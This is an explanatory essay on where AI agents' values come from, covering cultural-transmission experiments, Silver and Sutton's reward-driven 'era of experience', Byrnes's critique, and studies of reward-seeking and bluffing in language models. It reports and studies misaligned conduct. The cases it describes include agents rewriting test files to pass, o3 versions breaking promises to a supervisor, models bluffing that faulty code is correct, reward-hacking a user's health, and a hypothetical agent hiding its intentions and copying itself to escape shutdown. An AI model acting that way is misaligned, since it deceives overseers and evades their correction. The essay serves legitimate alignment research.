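In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that changed between episodes. It gained 1 point for each correct sphere and lost 1 for each wrong one. A scripted expert that knew the order was present part of the time. The agent had a memory, and an extra training signal trained it to keep track of the expert's position. Its reward came only from the spheres, so copying the expert helped only when it earned points.

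To see how much an agent owed to the expert, the researchers compared its score when the expert stayed for the whole episode (F), left halfway through (H), or never appeared (S). With E as the expert's own score, their measure was

½(F − S)/E + ½(H − S)/E.

An agent that can only follow the expert scores E when the expert is present throughout, half of E if the expert leaves halfway, and zero alone, so the measure is 0.75. The measure approaches 1 if the agent remembers the route after the expert leaves, and it is 0 if the agent does equally well without the expert.

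In a simple world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, but its score improved little. It then followed the expert, and the measure rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route, and the measure approached 1. Finally the measure fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to try different orders and work out the right one alone. It outscored the expert, which wasted time passing through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

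Agents that never saw an expert did not get this far. In a version with five spheres, where a randomly chosen order is right only one time in 12, they learned to avoid the spheres and scored zero. Following the expert gave the other agents enough reward to learn from. But Bhoopchand and colleagues stress that the agents needed further trial and error, not just copying, to reach the final phase.

The agent was not guaranteed to become independent either. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier and longer account of the project, describes training in which the world grew larger as the agent improved. Under this training, the agent remained dependent on the expert and never reached the fourth phase. A version trained on a wide range of tasks copied the expert's choice between two equally good directions in all 1,000 trials.

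That agent also copied mistakes. In one test, the expert demonstrated a wrong route and left, and the agent kept following it even though it was losing points and could observe its own reward. The researchers had trained it with an expert that followed the correct route, so it had little incentive to learn to use its reward to check what it copied, as a critical learner would.

### Passing skills down the generations

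An unreliable expert can teach an agent to be more selective. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, added errors to the expert's behaviour and showed the expert less and less often, until the agent had to act alone. They then removed the expert and let each new generation watch the best agent from the previous one. In one task, agents guessed a long sequence of digits, gaining or losing a point for each guess. In the others, they had to find goals in the right order or visit a set of cities by a short route without seeing where all the cities were.

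On the digit task, agents that had trained with a very accurate expert improved less over the generations than agents whose expert made more mistakes. Cook and colleagues attribute this to relying too much on copying. If the expert was too erratic, however, agents did not learn to copy at all. The goal-finding task required a more accurate, though still imperfect, expert, probably because following another agent was harder to learn.

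Pretraining does not similarly reward a language model for being selective. It trains the model to assign a higher probability to the writer's next word whether or not the writer was right, so any selection against bad examples has to come from the choice of text or from later training.

Cook and colleagues tested two ways of passing on what agents had learned. In the first, the network's weights stayed fixed and agents kept new knowledge in a short-term memory, as a language model does with the text of a conversation. In the second, each generation trained a new network from random weights while watching its predecessor. Both ways beat a single agent that learned for as long as all the generations together. On the digit task, networks that had learned from just one earlier generation outperformed a network that had trained alone for as long as five generations.

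Some of this gain came from starting afresh. Networks that train for a long time can settle too early on what they learned first, and resetting a few layers helped even when there was no predecessor to copy. Combining resets with copying worked better than either alone, which suggests that copying also contributed. On the route-planning task, the second method brought little further improvement after two generations.

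The researchers also chose the agent with the highest reward for the next generation to watch. For digits and routes, the reward measures everything that matters. If the reward had left out something important, this procedure could have passed on the habits of an agent that scored well by neglecting it.

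## Where would values come from in the proposed era of experience?

The less an agent imitates people, the more its behavior depends on what its reward measures. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, they argue that this will take AI well past human ability, and sketch how people could still steer it.

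Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero mastered closed problems with one exact reward. In the era of human data, language models learned a far wider range of tasks from text and human ratings, but they could not discover knowledge for themselves as AlphaZero had. The era of experience would combine AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge with the breadth of language models. Silver and Sutton see its beginnings in AlphaProof, which learned mostly from proofs it had generated itself.

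### Tasting the cake

Language models in 2025 mostly worked in short episodes, with little carried over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton propose that an agent should instead have one stream of experience that lasts for months or years. A health agent could follow someone's sleep, exercise and diet through a wearable device and change its advice as trends appeared. It could also accept a setback this week for a gain next year. Besides conversing, such agents would run code, operate software, point telescopes or control a robotic arm in a laboratory, and observe what happened.

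The agents' rewards would be grounded, which means they would come from the measured consequences of an action rather than from a person's judgement of it beforehand. People could still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was good. An expert who rates the cake after only reading the recipe is prejudging it.

Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually puts a ceiling on performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. If a Go teacher had graded AlphaGo Zero's moves, he might have marked down the unfamiliar corner play that later won games. But people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had, as when a reader checks a proof she could not have found. The ceiling is therefore probably higher than the Go example suggests, and prejudgement limits an agent most where good ideas look bad at first.

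But prejudgement is also one way people pass on what no individual can measure. A Tukanoan grandmother may be right to reject a shortcut in preparing manioc, even though a reward based on tonight's meal would favour it.

Silver and Sutton also expect agents to stop reasoning in human terms. They doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they worry that a system trained on human reasoning inherits its errors. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent could do the same with a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, a health agent would predict how each would probably change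 the user's heart rate and sleep.

This argument works for beliefs about the physical world, which an experiment can contradict, but it is weaker for values. An agent trained on the writings of a slave-owning society could learn from measurements that slaves died young, but not that their deaths mattered. For that, it would need a goal that already gave weight to their lives.

### "Improve my fitness"

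Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single measured signal makes a poor goal for a general assistant, which has to serve whatever purpose its user has. They sketch one possible remedy, in which the reward itself changes to suit the user:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and measurements from the world. It selects and combines the relevant measurements into a single number, the reward.
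3. The agent learns by trial and error to raise that number.
4. The user reports how satisfied she is, and training adjusts the reward network accordingly.

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, as given by the reward network. At the upper level, training looks for the network weights whose resulting policy leaves the user most satisfied. This saves human effort because the user gives her opinion only occasionally, while the device supplies measurements all day.

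For fitness, Silver and Sutton suggest combining heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. They give no formula, so suppose that the network starts with

reward = thousands of steps a day + 2 × hours of sleep − 0.2 × resting heart rate.

The user then complains that her knee hurts, and training subtracts 3 for every point of pain she reports on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the user does | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Heart rate | Reported pain | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
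|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 6,000 | 6.5 | 70 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trains gradually | 9,000 | 7 | 64 | 0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Walks on an injured knee | 14,000 | 9 | 64 | 4 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| Walks on it with painkillers | 14,000 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

At first, the agent earns the most reward by urging her to walk on the injured knee. All three measures improve, and her long nights of sleep, a sign of exhaustion, raise the reward further. After she complains of pain, gradual training earns more than walking on the injured knee. But painkillers bring her reported pain back to zero, so walking on the knee earns the most again while the joint gets worse. Persuading her to stop mentioning the pain would have the same effect on the reward.

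If the user complains again, the network can adjust again. The scheme therefore catches faults that she notices, blames on the agent and reports in time, which may cover most of what goes wrong with a fitness assistant. It misses harm that she cannot feel yet. If the joint takes ten years to fail, she may be satisfied with the agent for most of that time. It also misses harm to people who are never asked if they are satisfied, such as a partner who takes over the housework while she walks.

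### The benefits and risks they name

Silver and Sutton expect assistants that help people with their health, education and work over years, and agents that speed up science by designing experiments and learning from the results. They also warn that automation could displace workers, that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that move away from human data and ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

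Silver and Sutton think that learning from experience could also make AI safer in some respects. An agent that keeps learning could adapt to a pandemic or a broken piece of hardware, while a fixed system can become unsuited to a changing world. The agent could also detect that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop. People could correct a badly chosen reward in stages. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to do so. They suggest that signs of human concern would change the machine's reward long before then. They compare this to the way people revise one another's targets when they see someone gaming them, but concede that it guarantees nothing. Finally, physical experiments such as drug trials take time, which may slow down any AI that improves itself.

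### Would such an agent care about anyone?

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give RL agents good motives, agrees that agents of this kind could become far more capable than today's systems, but he thinks the proposed reward scheme would make them dangerous.

Byrnes begins with rewards that don't capture what their designers wanted, as with the painkillers. In a standard example, a program in a boat-racing game scored more points by going in circles, on fire, than by finishing the race. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may replace them with ones that always pass. He argues that adjusting the reward network doesn't solve this. Even if the network can weigh a hundred measurements in any combination, a better method of choosing among the combinations doesn't help if a powerful agent would do harm in pursuit of every one.

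A good reward might not produce a good goal either. These agents usually learn from past experience to estimate how much reward a plan will bring, and they choose plans by that estimate. It may be wrong about a plan unlike any they have tried. Byrnes, who regards the human brain as running a form of RL, uses people as an example. Many people refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would rate highly if they took it. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward. We approve of these choices in people, but if an AI agent did the same, a designer who relied on the reward to control it would have lost control.

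Developers normally deal with both problems by watching for bad behaviour, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but it fails once an agent can plan well enough to treat its own correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it may hide its intentions and copy itself elsewhere. Its visible behaviour would then appear to keep improving until its developers could no longer correct it.

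His last argument concerns social learning. Suppose an agent sees a man queue for ice cream. It learns that he wants ice cream, that queueing is possible, and that people who queue get served. None of this makes the agent want to queue unless it already wants ice cream. It could learn everything about human customs this way, including what people feel when someone breaks them, and treat the knowledge purely as information about obstacles and opportunities.

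Most people are different because they have social drives. They want to fit in and be liked, so seeing what others do changes what they want to do. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person she admires does it, and less likely if a person she despises does. Pretraining has a similar effect on a language model, but without a social drive. Training on text in which a writer apologises makes the model more likely to write an apology in the same situation, whereas an RL agent that watched the same person apologise would learn only what apologies achieve.

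### What can be said in reply

Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection and reply that people would correct the reward as they went along. Byrnes accepts this for weak agents, so the disagreement is about when an agent becomes able to evade correction, and whether anyone would notice in time. He gives no way to measure how close that point is, and Silver and Sutton report no tests of their scheme on weak or strong agents. Byrnes also claims that every combination of measurements would lead a powerful agent to do harm, but he supports this with examples and general reasoning, not a proof.

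One commenter on Byrnes's argument suggested that developers may have to solve the problem of misspecified rewards before they can build extremely capable agents, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is not much use. The same methods would then help with safety. Another commenter replied that patches tend to work in the situations developers have tried and fail in more extreme ones. Developers have a strong incentive to remove cheating that customers can see, a weaker one when customers can't see it, and none when it benefits the customer but harms someone else.

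Commenters also questioned whether reward would become the agent's goal. They suggested that RL might instead give it a collection of desires and aversions, as it may have done in people. Byrnes largely agrees. If an agent earns reward whenever someone presses a red button, he expects it to want the button pressed, but not necessarily to want to break open the wall and short the wire behind it. That would not make the agent safe, because it might still seize the button.

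A commenter argued that evolution supplied most of what people care about, culture added more, and individual trial and error added only a little. Where any mistake is fatal, a creature can survive only on what it has inherited. On this view, an agent would have to get its concern for people from its design or from imitation, not from a clever reward. Byrnes replied that evolution often works through reward. Falls killed our ancestors, so we inherited a fear of heights, and that fear teaches each of us to keep away from cliffs. He also thinks that people imitate others because imitating feels right to them.

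Sutton holds a similar view of imitation. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed, he points out that nobody can show a child how to move the muscles that pronounce "Paris". The child hears the word and has to find the movements herself. If imitation depends on reward, an agent will take up human norms only if something in its reward makes conforming worthwhile. Sutton and Byrnes mostly agree about this mechanism, but Byrnes objects that the proposed reward contains nothing that would make an agent conform.

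Byrnes himself offers the best defence of current systems. He accepts that when a language model seems kind, this is some evidence that it is, because it inherited most of its tendencies from people. His objection is to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from RL, so it applies fully to an agent that starts from nothing and less to a pretrained model with some RL added. How much less depends on how well the inherited tendencies survive the RL.

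Byrnes also thinks a safe reward probably exists, since some clever and ambitious people are kind. He hopes to find it by figuring out how human social drives work. Another commenter objected that this assumes good values grow out of human feelings. If there are objective moral truths, an agent's ability to discover them might matter more than the instincts it starts with.

### Is a grounded reward asocial?

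Silver and Sutton observe in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, so the era of experience may involve less asocial learning than it seems to. A dog learns only from experience, but much of its experience consists of people. Many of the signals they list as possible rewards also come from people, including profit, exam results, income and likes.

| Signal | What the agent's actions change | What people have already decided |
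|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | How often the heart beats | That a lower rate is healthier, and how low is too low |
| Spanish exam result | The learner's answers | Which Spanish is correct and which skills earn marks |
| Profit | Sales and expenses | Who owns what, and which harms a firm must pay for |
| Carbon dioxide level | The gas in the air | That it should fall, and what may be given up to achieve this |

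A Spanish exam reflects the judgement of many teachers, so an agent that learns to raise exam results is learning from those teachers, although it never copies them. People also choose the tasks, decide which measurements to record and build the graders. In the interview with Sequoia, Javed objects to machine-generated training data because human experts must decide which data is good, and asks who would produce the data if all the engineers went on holiday. One could ask the same about the rewards. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, users at least would still supply goals and complaints.

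The reward network may carry even more culture than the signals do. To connect the words "improve my fitness" with the right measurements, it has to learn what people mean by fitness, most obviously by training on human text. The network that scores the agent would then contain the inherited prior, whatever the agent itself had learned from. Human values could reach the agent this way, but the agent would search for whatever the network scored highly, including its mistakes, much as the programs trained to beat KataGo found positions that it evaluated wrongly.

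Calling reinforcement learning "asocial" is therefore accurate about how the agent finds its methods but misleading about where its goals come from. A person who works out alone how to win at chess has learned asocially, but other people invented the game and decided what counts as winning.

Still, a reward conveys much less of a culture than text does. A pass or fail gives an agent at most one bit of information per attempt, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A rating from 1 to 10 gives at most about 3.3 bits. A page of 300 words gives 300 bits even if each word carries only one. An agent can make up the difference in quantity by trying a million times, but it gets a million answers to the same question, so if the reward leaves out the partner's housework, more attempts won't add it.

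An agent also can't tell from a single reward of 7.2 whether the trouble was the knee or the lack of sleep. In a letter, a doctor might tell a patient to stop if the pain is sharp but not if it is dull, explain why, and add that the decision is the patient's. An agent could learn the rule about pain by trial and error if the measurements were good enough, but it could hardly learn from heart rates that patients have the right to refuse advice.

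Designers can reward only what they know to be valuable. Text can also pass on practices that the writer doesn't understand. A woman who writes down how her mother prepared maize will include the lime, even if she doesn't know what it does. If designers replace text with measurements they choose, they lose the useful parts of a tradition that its own members can't explain, along with the parts that are useless or cruel.

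Google researchers Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that the major transitions in the history of life, from many-celled organisms to human culture, were highly social. They expect general AI to arrive through societies of agents that can do together what no single model can. On that view, even a machine that ignored human culture would soon be learning from other machines.

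### Two companies in 2026

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026, the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in the largest first funding round in European history, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Four of the six new cofounders came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. In June, the company chose Google Cloud as its computing supplier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

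Ineffable Intelligence's plan goes further than the 2025 paper, which allowed for agents that first learned from people. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would learn without pretraining or imitation, in a world designed to teach it. Index Ventures, another investor, expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics without human data, according to its page *The Superlearner*. Investors have reasons to make a plan sound bold, and AlphaStar needed human games to get started. If the company builds such a system, Byrnes's objection will apply in full, because the system will have no human habits to fall back on and will get all its culture from whoever designs its world and rewards.

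As of late 2026, Ineffable does not appear to have publicly explained how it would choose those rewards or keep the system safe. Silver has personally endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Sutton has long criticised large-scale pretraining, and he did so again in a May lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In July he and Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton as calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab wants to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that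 this is impossible with current technology for the trillion-parameter network they have in mind, because its memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts. He hopes to reach that goal in five to ten years with a team that starts very small.

The technical obstacle is that a network that updates on one new example tends to damage what it has already learned. Oak Lab's founders plan to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely move, and to keep adding new units with random weights so that the network can keep learning.

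The founders are less hostile to inherited knowledge than their reputation suggests. Sutton told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, and Javed had no objection to pretraining as long as the system kept learning afterwards. Javed also wants agents to encounter human culture through experience and learn from it. Byrnes uses the example of Ahmed in the queue to ask whether agents would adopt that culture's norms or only learn what people expect of them, a question the founders did not discuss. When an interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant, Sutton said that he did not think so at all, and that the world would become more interesting for them.

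Continual learning would also make an agent's values harder to test. Developers now test a language model before release, and its weights then stay the same until the next version. An Oak Lab agent would keep changing in use, and Javed wants each user to be able to teach a separate copy. Two copies that behaved identically when tested could treat people quite differently a year later, depending on whom each had worked for and what it had been rewarded for.

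## Do models' values shift from text towards reward as reinforcement learning grows?

If reward is replacing human text as the source of a language model's values, the model's behavior should depend more on what its grader rewards as reinforcement learning continues. This is hard to observe because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave the same way whenever helping earns a high score.

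In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They were looking for reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards even when users or developers want something else.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

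Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on documents from a different invented world. In the first copy's world, OpenAI's grader rewards Python code that builds lists with comprehensions, a one-line alternative to loops, while users prefer loops. In the second copy's world, the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions. Both copies then got the same programming tasks. The model's code follows the grader's preference if the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, and the users' preference if it writes fewer.

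Each copy trained on about 9,200 blog posts, company memos, news articles and other documents written by a language model. The documents described what the grader and the users wanted. They left out how any AI system behaved, because the copies might have imitated that behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may disbelieve such a statement or take it for a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and chose the users' style.

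Early experiments gave misleading results because the documents described only one party's wishes. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Setting the grader's wishes directly against another party's removes this ambiguity.

The measure of reward-seeking is

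R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A rate that is already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers usually compared log-odds, log[R/(1 − R)], instead of the rates themselves. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% both count as about 1.

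To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, it failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned towards the grader, and training had moved it towards users in every test. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing versions of one model than for ranking the parties a single model tries to please.

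### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in an RL run that trained its capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three choices of style, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the documents set the grader against users, the leadership or an invented EU law on coding style. When the documents instead set two of these alternatives against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so RL had not just made the model respond more strongly to documents in general.

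The researchers also tested honesty, because using a loop instead of a comprehension harms nobody. An agent needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish a coding task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

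| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken promises about as often before it saw the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its conduct, even though the documents that said this also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

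Training that rewarded cheating had an even clearer effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used RLVR to train two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to alter the test files instead of solving the tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. These figures cover only one style choice, between comprehensions and loops, in short Python tasks. But the documents never mentioned altering test files, so the training seems to have taught the models something more general than how to do that.

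### How strong is the o3 result?

The trend comes from a single RL run, and it varied between tasks. On a set of ordinary Python exercises, the estimated probability that the gap had grown at all ranged from 60% to 81%, depending on who the grader was compared with. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users had probably shrunk. Most of the tasks were also short, whereas reward-seeking would matter most in long projects.

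Planting beliefs creates further problems. All four versions recalled the invented facts accurately when asked, but the late version brought them up more often while it worked, so its larger response might have come partly from better use of memory. The gap still grew when the analysis included only answers whose reasoning recalled the facts correctly. That check is weak for the early version, because in ten of the tests it kept at most 1.1% of that version's answers. Training on 20 million tokens of fiction may also change a model in unintended ways.

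Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from another developer, Anthropic, which found that internal signs of unspoken reasoning about graders became stronger as Claude Fable 5 trained. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, so the 87% doesn't describe the model people used. That training may have removed the tendency or only hidden it.

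### The inheritance inside a reward

Even when a model's behavior follows reward, the reward may contain values from text. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from a network called a reward model, which developers usually build from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, all built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

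The researchers asked each reward model 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score it gave to every token in its vocabulary. They compared words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about communion, such as "love" and "family". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

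The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave to these words after pretraining, before any training on preferences. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after that much training.

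One-word answers show little about what a model would do after training on these rewards. But the result makes it harder to treat text and reward as competing sources of values, since a model that learned everything from such a reward would still absorb some of what the reward model had inherited. Unit tests have no pretraining, so RLVR on code can't pass on inherited values in this way, apart from whatever the people who wrote the tests brought to them. Silver and Sutton's scheme could, because it uses a neural network to translate a user's wishes into a reward.

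### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through the stages after pretraining. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

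Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the answers. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, hardly changed its share of neutral answers but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. Both shifts matched the slant of the training data. On the topics tested, 72% of the sampled WildChat material was neutral and 67% of the Alpaca material was supportive, although both datasets mainly serve to teach models to follow instructions.

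Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on preferences rarely changes these opinions. Their figures for one standard dataset fit this conclusion better on abortion than on climate change. No answer category moved by more than 13 points on abortion, but on climate change one method raised support by 27 points and PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, by 20.

They attribute the general stability to the data. In popular preference datasets, the better and worse answers usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style, so training on them does little to change a model's position. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, raised support for immigration by 53 points. PPO still moved it by no more than two points in either direction. PPO penalises a model for departing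 from its earlier version, and a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts, so inherited opinions persisted under PPO partly because of the penalty size chosen.

The study did not test RLVR. A program that checks code provides even less information about immigration than a typical preference dataset does, so RLVR would probably change a model's opinions on such topics little, unless it did so as a side effect.

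Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found similar persistence in conduct. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning without RL to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. They behaved very similarly in ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful requests and in how often they cheated when asked to make a program faster, which is the conduct one might most expect RL to change. The researchers caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

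Some of this inheritance may have begun as a response to reward, if earlier RL-trained models wrote the fine-tuning examples. It can also be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering examples of bad behaviour out of the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

### When bluffing pays

Behavior that a model inherits from human text is less secure when training directly rewards the opposite. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when RLVR will teach a model to claim something it has reason to think false.

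Suppose a model has to judge the booking function, which wrongly reports a clash between a booking that ends at ten and another that starts at ten. If the model answers "buggy", it can give those two bookings as a counterexample, which a program can confirm. If it answers "correct", tests cannot confirm that, because a faulty program can still pass them. So if the model is rewarded for "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it is also rewarded for bluffing on every faulty program that the tests miss.

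Let b be the reward for the bluff, r the reward for a valid counterexample and p the probability that an attempted counterexample is valid. An attempt then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b for certain. Bottman and Oblomkov trained with GRPO but did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr),

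attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

Suppose that a bluff earns b = 1, a valid counterexample earns r = 1.2, and an attempt to find one succeeds with probability p = 0.75. An attempt then earns 0.9 on average, less than a bluff. If two of eight answers are bluffs and the rest are attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.075 and each attempt −0.025, so training makes bluffing more likely. By this reasoning, honesty should survive if pr/b is greater than 1, but standard GRPO has a different threshold.

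The prediction held in seven conditions with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, in the sense that no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. Small differences in reward had large effects. In a logic task that stood in for code, one model gave the honest verdict 99% of the time before RL. When a proven honest answer paid about 1.39 times as much as a bluff, the model was still honest 94–98% of the time at the end of training. When the honest answer paid only 1.04 times as much, the model was honest at most 3% of the time after 100 updates.

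The threshold can move during training because the model's attempts improve with practice. Just below the threshold, at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first fell towards bluffing, then recovered to 68–85% honesty as the model learned to give valid proofs more often. In a control experiment, honest verdicts earned the reward at random, at the model's original success rate, whether or not the proof was valid. All four control runs collapsed because better proofs no longer earned more reward.

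Rewarding a model for calling correct programs "correct" also makes it more likely to say "correct" about faulty ones, which is why honesty can fall at first even above the threshold. If the reward for "buggy" is too high, the model instead becomes more likely to call correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 3, two code models called only about half of the correct programs correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the bluffing models still represented the truth internally. Before RL, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish the two kinds of logic problem. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the same probe still ranked a random pair of problems correctly 92–99% of the time. RL had changed what the models reported, but they still contained much of the information needed for an honest report.

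Rewards also affect whether a model learns to admit ignorance. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. If wrong answers instead carry a penalty λ, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, so "I don't know" scores better once λ exceeds p/(1 − p). For a model that was right 70% of the time on school mathematics, this threshold is about 2.3. When the penalty was far above that, the model learned to say "I don't know" even to problems it could probably have solved.

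These models were small, most had been fine-tuned for the task beforehand, and nobody had tried to give them an honest character. A larger model with more varied training might resist for longer.

### Opinions, conduct and sensitivity to graders

These studies measured different things, so their results can all be true. RLVR on code could leave a model's stated views on immigration unchanged while making its behavior in coding tasks depend more on what the grader rewards. A model might also say that promises matter and then break one to finish a task.

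Models that behave alike can also differ in how much their behavior depends on their beliefs about the grader. Imagine two models that each keep 91% of their promises. One would keep doing so whatever it believed about the grader, while the other would break most of them if it learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks. An ordinary honesty test would give both the same score. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the difference either. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 both reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts, but new beliefs about the grader changed the late version's honesty far more.

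A model can become more sensitive to graders without acquiring new values. A student who has always wanted good marks may start writing longer essays once she learns that the examiner likes them. Her behaviour changes because she knows more, but her aim stays the same. Similarly, a model could inherit a wish for approval from human text and learn during RL whose approval counts.

Højmark and colleagues' design partly controls for this, because the early and late versions received the same information about what the grader wanted. But that information matters only to a model that thinks a grader is present. If RL had taught the late version that coding tasks usually come with a grader, it would respond more strongly to the documents even if it cared no more about reward than the early version did. It would help separate the explanations to compare the two versions when both have equally strong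 evidence that a grader is present, and again when both have equally strong evidence that there is none.

The motive is also uncertain. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possibilities, such as a model that wants developers to deploy it, regardless of how much reward it earns.

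### Does reward create a character or select one?

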